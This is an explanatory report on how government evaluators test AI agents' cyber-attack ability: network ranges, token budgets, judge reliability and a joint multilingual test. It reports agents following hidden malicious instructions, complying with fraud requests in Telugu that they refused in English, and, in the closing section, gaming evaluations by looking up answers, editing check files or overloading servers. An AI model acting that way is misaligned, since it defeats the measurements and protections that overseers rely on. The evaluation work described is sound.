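In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement to business leaders. They expected the most advanced models to transform attack and defence and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

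The agencies advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with systems that no longer receive updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new but considered it more urgent because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

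The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed the warning over the following months. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

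The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. At least one Russian group already uses AI this way, if Anthropic's attribution is right.

Evidence of a general surge in attacks is mixed so far. Software makers have issued security fixes at record rates, but as of November, British officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Both findings may hold, since attackers could exploit flaws sooner without causing more incidents.

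Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. In its annual report, the agency expects defenders to keep the structural advantage in the longer term because they control their own systems and can change them. It adds that this will require investment and careful adoption.

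A British government pilot called Project DROMOS used advanced AI to search official networks for weaknesses and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents.

The NCSC strengthened its warning on 1 December, after two models solved the hardest cyber range AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now wants organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet and install urgent fixes within hours. To judge whether that is fast enough, officials need to know how long an agent takes to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. Evaluators can supply that figure if they record the time and cost of each success as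 well as the success rate.

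## The UK's simulated networks, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range behind the NCSC's December warning, is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but when AISI first used it, two OpenAI models solved it in every run they finished. Until April 2026, no model had completed even The Last Ones, an easier network AISI had built earlier.

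### Why AISI moved from puzzles to networks

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, making its tests harder as models improved. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles and then added cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete any expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

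Even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill in isolation. A real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines and take skilled people from hours to weeks. The attacker has to decide where to go next, keep track of what earlier steps revealed and recover when an approach fails. A range tests whether an agent can do all this without help.

*CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix errors they caused themselves. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the operational risk. These failures suggest that such tests overestimate it, since good puzzle scores can hide the failures and make an agent look like a better attacker than it is.

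Evaluators can't calculate how an agent will perform on a range from its puzzle scores. If an attack had 32 steps, each as hard as an expert puzzle, an agent with a 73% success rate and one try at each step would complete the attack about once in 24,000 attempts (0.73³²). Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in three of ten attempts. Many of the steps are presumably easier than an expert puzzle, and an agent on a range can usually try again.

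### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The range in the Kimi K3 test has the same number of steps and the same time estimate. The designers planted a route through the network, and the agent starts with network access.

The evaluators count completed steps, so they could compare models long before any model finished the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the whole attack.

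Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model release.

The results on The Last Ones only weakly support that lesson. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. AISI had better evidence from its second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint solved it in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved it before. A government that relies on a pre-deployment evaluation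 therefore needs to know which version the evaluators tested and whether the developer changed the model afterwards.

The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower also needs explaining. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range and never properly tried the industrial part. Someone who read only that it had failed might have concluded, without evidence from the test, that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

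AISI qualified the April result much as it later qualified Kimi K3's. The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

### How much text an agent may use

AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit. AISI expected a larger budget to improve the results further, so the score of three in ten depended partly on the token limit.

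Evaluators used to choose much smaller token budgets because older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that this had begun to change with models released in November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time.

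A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, which is a problem for an agent working for that long. AISI's scaffold included a tool that compresses the earlier part of a run, so that the agent can continue without losing all record of what it did. Without something like this, an agent can make little use of a large budget.

In these tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would gain about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, but the additional tokens would cost ten times as much. A single run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each, which makes the total expensive.

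Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again when evaluators keep paying for runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for routine testing. It may be too low for estimating the worst case, because a state intelligence service might pay ten times that for one important target.

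In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a team at AISI (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the question more widely, combining results from The Last Ones and 71 security puzzles with new tests in programming, mathematics and medicine. Larger budgets substantially improved performance in several of these fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a fixed, small budget may understate progress more with each generation.

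McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of performance against budget and comparing generations of models over the same range of budgets. The high-budget end suggests what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low-budget end what someone with little money could. The researchers chose simple, general methods to bring out performance, so even their high-budget results may fall short of what a determined attacker could get from the same models. Their cyber data came from earlier tests with only five attempts per task, and they left it out of some comparisons.

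### The pace of improvement

AISI's trend figures use a fixed budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. This understates what current models can do but makes results comparable over time.

The trend figures use a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. AISI bases task length on its estimate of how long a cybersecurity expert would need for each puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

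In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Time horizons would multiply by about 2.8 a year at the first rate and by about 5.9 at the second. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

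Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. At the February rate, a model that started at Sonnet 4.5's level in September 2025 would have reached about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest puzzles, each of which would take experts eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time without it.

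These scores are so high that AISI could no longer measure the two models' time horizons precisely. With the token limit removed, it could not calculate them at all. Six tasks is also a small sample. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of all its puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had few timings for the longest puzzles. In its May analysis, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

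### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research networks. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

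The most important difference from The Last Ones was that AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find. A planted route guarantees that a solution exists, so a failed run shows that the agent missed it. Without one, the agent may have failed because it was too weak or because the network was secure. Success is more informative, though, because the agent must have found weaknesses that the designers had not intended.

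The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network. It started with network access but no login details, and the evaluators told it only the objective. Between 10 and 13 November 2026, they tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. The internet connection was off, unlike in the tests that AISI had paused earlier that year.

The table combines the results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with the times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

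| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

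GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used the five-hour figure, although the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to news coverage that compared the five-hour run with five months of human work, because people spent those months building the test, not solving it. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder.

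A tighter token budget could easily have hidden the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 73 million would have stopped about half of its runs before they finished, reducing its successes from 12 to about six. If cost is roughly proportional to tokens, the fastest run used about 22 million, so a limit of 10 million might have left the model with no successes.

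AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges and called it original security research. By contrast, Graham had testified that the 2025 espionage campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. AISI said the new results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for cyber ability.

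### How much 12 out of 12 proves

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might still fail sometimes. The standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 0.025 to the power of 1/12.

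For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower end is about 72%. The test provides no evidence that either model is more reliable, although the newer one was clearly faster and cheaper. Similarly, a model that failed all 12 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

More runs would narrow the interval. GPT-6.2 Astra would need 72 straight successes to raise the lower end to 95%. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $12,000 in model usage, which seems small beside the cost of five months of specialists' time. Whether they are worth the money depends on the decision. The extra precision would hardly change a judgement about danger, because an attacker who can try twice has a 93% chance of at least one success even if each attempt works only 74% of the time (1 − 0.26²). An agency that wanted to use such an agent to check its own networks every week would have more reason to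 pay for the extra runs.

The interval only covers chance variation between attempts on this network. Even a thousand more runs on the same range would not show how often the models could take over other companies' networks. A few runs on each of several different ranges would be better evidence.

Evaluators also need to restore a range to its original state after each run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model used progress that another model had already made against the same target. RAND treats this as a threat to organisations that only partly clean up after an attack. In a capability assessment, leftover progress could also give a model credit for work it had not done.

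### Limits of the Zero Energy result

The test's most serious flaw was a configuration mistake that gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The agents had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the company. Their successes therefore show what the models could do after gaining initial access. They are poor evidence that the models could have broken in from outside, although Constantin and others reported the result as a break-in.

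AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so public users of GPT-6.2 Astra would face protections that the agent in the test did not. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had released the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra checks on customers who want broader access. Estimating real-world risk would also require testing how well those measures work.

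Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks and responding to them. A security team might have noticed unusual activity during a 15-hour run and disconnected the affected machines.

Some of the technical defences were also weaker than they could have been. Zorz notes that a Windows feature that helps protect login details was turned off because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least two months behind when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them. Many real organisations are also slow to install updates, so in this respect the range resembles an ordinary network more than a well-run one.

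The network's small size could have made the attack easier or harder, because an attacker had less to explore but also fewer potential ways in. The network had no real users, no old equipment left in place and no cloud services, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. The goal was also narrow, since the agent only had to gain control and did not have to steal or damage anything.

AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person directing the agent could improve performance. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and in the known cases people usually directed the agents. The description is fair for the models' abilities in this environment, but it does not mean they would do at least as well on a real network, where defenders might respond and the agent might not start with a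 foothold.

Zero Energy is good evidence that a hidden mistake by an employee or a single stolen device could have severe consequences, even in a network with many standard protections. Officials could not use it to estimate how many British companies the models could break into or how much damage the models would do.

### Tests that models outgrow

Success rates on Zero Energy differed clearly between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. Both Astra models reached the maximum success rate, so that measure can't separate them from each other or from any better model. Time and cost are worth recording because they can still show improvement, though they can't show whether a model could handle a harder network.

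When models already score near the maximum on a test, a large improvement can look small. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of only six percentage points. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol got the lowest possible score and GPT-6 Astra got the highest.

The two sets of results also show that people use the word "hardened" loosely. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but the model solved AISI's hardened range in every completed run. The two findings may be compatible, since the defences, goals and starting positions differed. To compare such results, a government needs a list of the defences active in each test.

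Other tests also began to reach their limits in 2026. RAND suggests that capture-the-flag tasks may soon no longer distinguish between models, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* finds that models are starting to approach the maximum score on many benchmarks for single cyber tasks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent completed both exercises that had no active defence, one of which simulated a technology company's network with about 20 machines.

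The pattern extends to industrial systems. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that models achieved every objective in eight scenarios at an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. In one case, the agent went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Six months earlier, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower, but the scenarios were different, so comparing these results does not directly measure progress.

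*AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark published in June 2026, found more serious weaknesses. It concluded that the best models were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed less obvious ways in, produced very different results from one run to the next and struggled with long sequences of actions after the initial breach. Less than six months later, the two Astra models showed none of this unreliability on Zero Energy. The June tests also found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. This may still be true, because Zero Energy had nobody to notice such signs.

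A new range can be out of date by the time it opens. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they slightly more than double during the five months it takes to build something like Zero Energy. To stay challenging for another year, the range would need tasks roughly 12 times as long as models can complete when building starts. AISI measured this trend on small puzzles, so it may not apply to whole networks, and the newest models improved faster than the trend. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown.

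Evaluators therefore need tests that start well above the level of current models, and they need to produce them faster. But if every model fails a range, evaluators can't use it to rank them. Counting intermediate steps, as on The Last Ones, partly solves this problem by showing progress before any model completes the range. Steps are harder to count when nobody knows the route in advance.

Replacing the contents of a test can be quicker than building a new one. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the rebuilt version left plenty of room to measure improvement.

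Active defenders would probably add more difficulty than a larger network. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, despite its gains elsewhere. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring, endpoint protection and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but still lacks an active response. RAND also recommends including active defenders.

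AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold inside it. Evaluators will then be able to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside, which the configuration mistake prevented. AISI also plans to test other companies' models on the range. Until it does, the results can't show whether OpenAI's models are better than others at this kind of attack.

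Older ranges are still useful for testing weaker models. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on a 32-step range in July 2026, about as many as Opus 4.6 had managed on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6, one of the leading closed models, came out in February, so by this measure Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release the weights, was about five months behind. Governments can use such estimates to judge how long it will take for an ability first seen in a restricted model to appear in one that anyone can download.

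## The international joint test of how settings change agent scores

A government using another government's test result needs to know how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the way the evaluators ran the test. The International Network of evaluating bodies studied this in its third joint testing exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records that the Network first released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The full report came out as a research paper in January 2026.

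All ten members of the Network except the United States took part, although the cyber tests used software written by CAISI. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

The joint test's main aim was improving testing methods, "not ranking models", according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Agent testing was still new, and the Network's earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change the results. The report identifies the models only by letters.

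### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

The fraud and leaks strand used 156 tasks in English, which the participants translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user openly asked the agent to do something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. The rest were ambiguous. For example, the user might ask the agent to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts, and a safe agent would ask which one.

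The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller, an open-weight model, passed about 23%. Seah and colleagues ran each agent only once per language, so a pass rate of 46% in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Language had no consistent effect. The larger agent's pass rate fell from 60% in English to 51% in French, while the smaller agent's rose from 24% to 35%. Both did worse in Telugu than in English. Both agents refused an English request to pose as a phone company's customer service and send a customer a fraudulent link, but carried out the same request in Telugu.

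A higher pass rate did not always mean that an agent was safer. Canada's team found that the agents resisted some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions. The agents also failed more often to use their tools in Farsi. The team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Evaluators therefore need to record technical failures separately from refusals, or a better model could later appear to have suddenly become less safe.

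### How often model judges disagreed with people

Two other models judged the agents' transcripts by choosing from a list of ways to pass or fail. Human reviewers labelled the same runs, and the organisers kept the models' verdicts off the main review sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers.

The larger judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time and the smaller one about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one, whose developer claimed support only for English. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

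In most languages the judges were too lenient. Some passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, whereas people failed it for partly complying. In another case, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. One judge recorded an outright refusal despite noting that the agent had started a harmful task. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people.

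The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. If people pass 46% of runs and a judge disagrees on 23%, the judge's pass rate would be 69% if every error were lenient and 46% if the errors cancelled out. Japan's results include large errors in both directions. On English leak tasks with hidden instructions, people passed one agent 84% of the time and the judge passed it 28% of the time. On ambiguous English tasks, people passed the other agent 28% of the time and the judge passed it 72% of the time. Each group had only 25 tasks, but gaps of 56 and 44 percentage points are too large to come from a few borderline cases.

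Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of reviewers gave the same safety verdict on 80% of 160 agent runs. A judge based on GPT-5.4 matched individual reviewers 78% of the time, and 85% of the time on runs where both reviewers agreed. The joint test used different tasks, and Seah and colleagues mention disagreements among its reviewers but give no overall rate. Some of the 23% may therefore reflect unclear cases, which a better judge would not resolve.

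Newer AI judges still have trouble with long transcripts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three recent models with human majority verdicts on 200 runs by coding agents. The models agreed strongly with people on narrow checks, such as those on file reading. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, a kind of judgement government evaluators often need, because this required tracking every action from start to finish.

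The judge's instructions also need testing. In the joint test, the first version of these instructions listed only ways to fail, and the judge sometimes marked successful runs as failures, so the organisers added definitions of a pass. France noticed that the prompt also asked the judge to identify the type of task, which the organisers already knew, and tried a version without that step.

NAAIMES suggests a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample of human verdicts to correct the judge's score. In a simple case, a judge passes 69% of 1,000 runs. People check a random 100 and find that the judge's pass rate on those runs is 15 points too high, so they lower the overall rate to 54%. The corrected rate is still uncertain because the sample is small, but the evaluators have removed the known bias without reading all 1,000 transcripts.

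### The effect of each setting in the cyber tests

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two open models, called Model E and Model F. They used two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier InterCode, with 79. By default, an agent had ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running command-line instructions and Python programs. The testers then changed one setting at a time and estimated its effect with a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty.

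| Setting | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Cybench or InterCode | The largest effect: success rates of about 8% to 11% on Cybench and 57% to 68% on InterCode |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token budget | 2.5 million or 5 million | Almost no extra successes from the larger budget |
| Prompt | Extra reasoning instructions or a worked example | No significant overall effect, though InterCode scores fell by one to six points |
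| Tools | No command-line tool or no Python tool | No significant overall effect on success, but much higher token use |
| Temperature, which controls randomness | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |

The temperature result shows how a hidden setting can spoil a comparison. Model F also had limits that excluded unlikely words, while Model E had almost none, so the same temperature allowed Model E much more variety. From the lowest temperature to the highest, Model E tried about 142% more different commands on InterCode, and its average score fell by 39%. The detailed analysis attributes the decline to Model E, but the report's key findings swap the two models. AISI's summary repeats the mistake, so a reader who used only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

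When the testers removed a tool, the agents usually worked around its absence, for example by starting Python from the command line. But on InterCode, removing the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The success rate alone would not show this increase, and under a tighter budget the missing tool could have caused many more failures.

About half of the InterCode tasks had mixed results over ten attempts (39 of the 79 for Model E and 45 for Model F). A single attempt at each task could therefore have given a quite different list of solved tasks. Five attempts may be enough to estimate an average, but they can easily miss a rare success. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten.

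Transcripts helped to explain the token results. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but more tokens did not help, because its reasoning had stalled in 55% of the runs the analysts checked and it often repeated plans that had already failed. Model F more often stopped early, explicitly giving up in about 40% of its failed runs. The two models needed different kinds of elicitation, which the analysts could not have learned from the scores alone.

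The testers also found faults in the tests. A keyword search detected possible technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults probably made the models look weaker than they were, although other agents might have worked around these problems.

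The test used only two open models, too few to show how settings affect AI agents in general. The testers tried only two alternative prompts, and the confidence intervals were wide, so an effect may exist even where they found "no significant effect". Scores on Cybench were also already low, so an unhelpful setting could not lower them much.

Seah and colleagues warned that the finding on token budgets might not apply to more capable models, and UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that it does not. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon on security puzzles grew from about 40 minutes to four hours. The estimated rate of progress also increased by about 60%. Evaluators can still use the joint test's method of estimating results at smaller budgets by counting the successful runs that finished within each limit. One set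 of long runs can therefore show where a score stops rising.

### One model with two very different scores

An agent's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's model.

The standard scaffold carried forward only the notes the model selected. The adapted one also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. With reasoning effort set to "low", the difference was even greater, as the model scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the adapted one. The adapted scaffold cost less at every effort setting, so the standard scaffold's lower scores did not come from spending less.

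ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard scaffold puts every developer's model under the same conditions, so its scores suit comparisons between models. The adapted scaffold shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so an official deciding how dangerous a model could be should give more weight to that result. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores and label them clearly, which would be a sensible rule for governments too.

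### Using another government's result

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules when comparing models, but allows different prompts and settings if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. Two governments could therefore use different scaffolds and still produce comparable evidence, as long as they score success the same way and disclose what they did.

The record has to include the model version, the company hosting it, the test code, the prompts and the sampling settings. The host matters because some hosts run compressed or wrongly configured copies that perform worse. NAAIMES also wants evaluators to keep the full logs of the agent and any model judge.

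Repeated runs are necessary even when two laboratories use identical settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six combinations of model and scaffold ten times each on a set of programming tasks. Each combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The variation can be much larger on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. A four-point difference between two governments' single-run scores may therefore be due to chance.

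*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by the country's industry department (ISED), makes a similar point about the number of test questions. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose the judge model's version and prompt, how much of its grading people checked, and any ties to the developer. It proposes that evaluators share sensitive details with trusted governments but not the public, which could let another institute check a cyber result without publishing the attack.

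The joint test provides only limited evidence that governments can reproduce each other's results. The three bodies in the cyber strand ran baseline tests to make their set-ups consistent, but the report does not show how closely their scores matched. Because the models are anonymous, an outside government can't repeat the test on the same versions.

Network members agree that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that report templates help, but not on how flexible the templates should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. AISI reported that after their 2026 meeting in Seoul, members planned further guidance, particularly on agents. As a practical first step, two institutes could run the same small set of tasks on the same named model, exchange the logs, and explain any differences before either relies on the other's larger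 tests.

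## Agents that cheat on tests, and how evaluators respond

Even if two governments agree on every setting, an agent can earn its score through a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old transcripts for such shortcuts. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Under this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule or intending to deceive anyone.

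Evaluators divide cases of cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

Models may learn to cheat during training. Developers reward a model for solving practice tasks, and if a task has a loophole, the model can learn to get the reward without solving the task. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* lists earlier cases outside government. The testing company Scale AI found models looking up answers on a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common tests that agents could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

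### How CAISI searched its transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for its staff to read, so it built a tool that used AI models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Three different models reviewed each transcript and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

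The reviewers needed the intended solution because security puzzles hide their answers in many ways, and without it they often mistook legitimate work for cheating. Staff deliberately made early versions of the tool oversensitive because they could discard false alarms but would never see the cases it missed.

People checked every reported case of successful cheating. This removed false alarms but could not find missed cases, so the rates are minimums. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and the number of attempts varied from test to test, so the results can't be used to rank models by honesty.

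| Test | Shortcut | Runs solved by cheating | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | At least 0.3% | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Looking up a later version of the code | At least 0.1% | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the automatic checks without a proper repair | At least 0.2% | o4-mini on five tasks |
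| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known software flaws) | Causing the required effect without using the intended flaw | At least 4.8% | Several, including Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o |

The percentages combine all the models, which can hide a problem with one of them. Five models each tried the 498 SWE-bench tasks once. The five cases from o4-mini are 0.2% of all those runs but 1% of o4-mini's runs.

CVE-Bench had the highest rate of cheating because its scoring program checked only whether the agent had caused a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding, and not whether it had used the required flaw to do so. Some agents overloaded the server instead. Several models found the same gaps in the same few tasks. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, so one faulty task could move a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

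CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench, some agents edited the files that checked their work, but this didn't change their scores because the scoring system restored the files before grading. The rates in the table are therefore low in large part because of how the tests were built, and a carelessly built test could have much higher rates.

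### What a shortcut does to a score

Cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is, and the score is proportionally most inflated when the true score is low. If 4.8 percentage points of a 60% score came from cheating, the model would still have solved about 55% of the tasks properly. If the same 4.8 points were part of a 10% score, almost half of the model's apparent successes would be false. Cheating can also distort rankings by placing a model that cheats above one that does the intended task.

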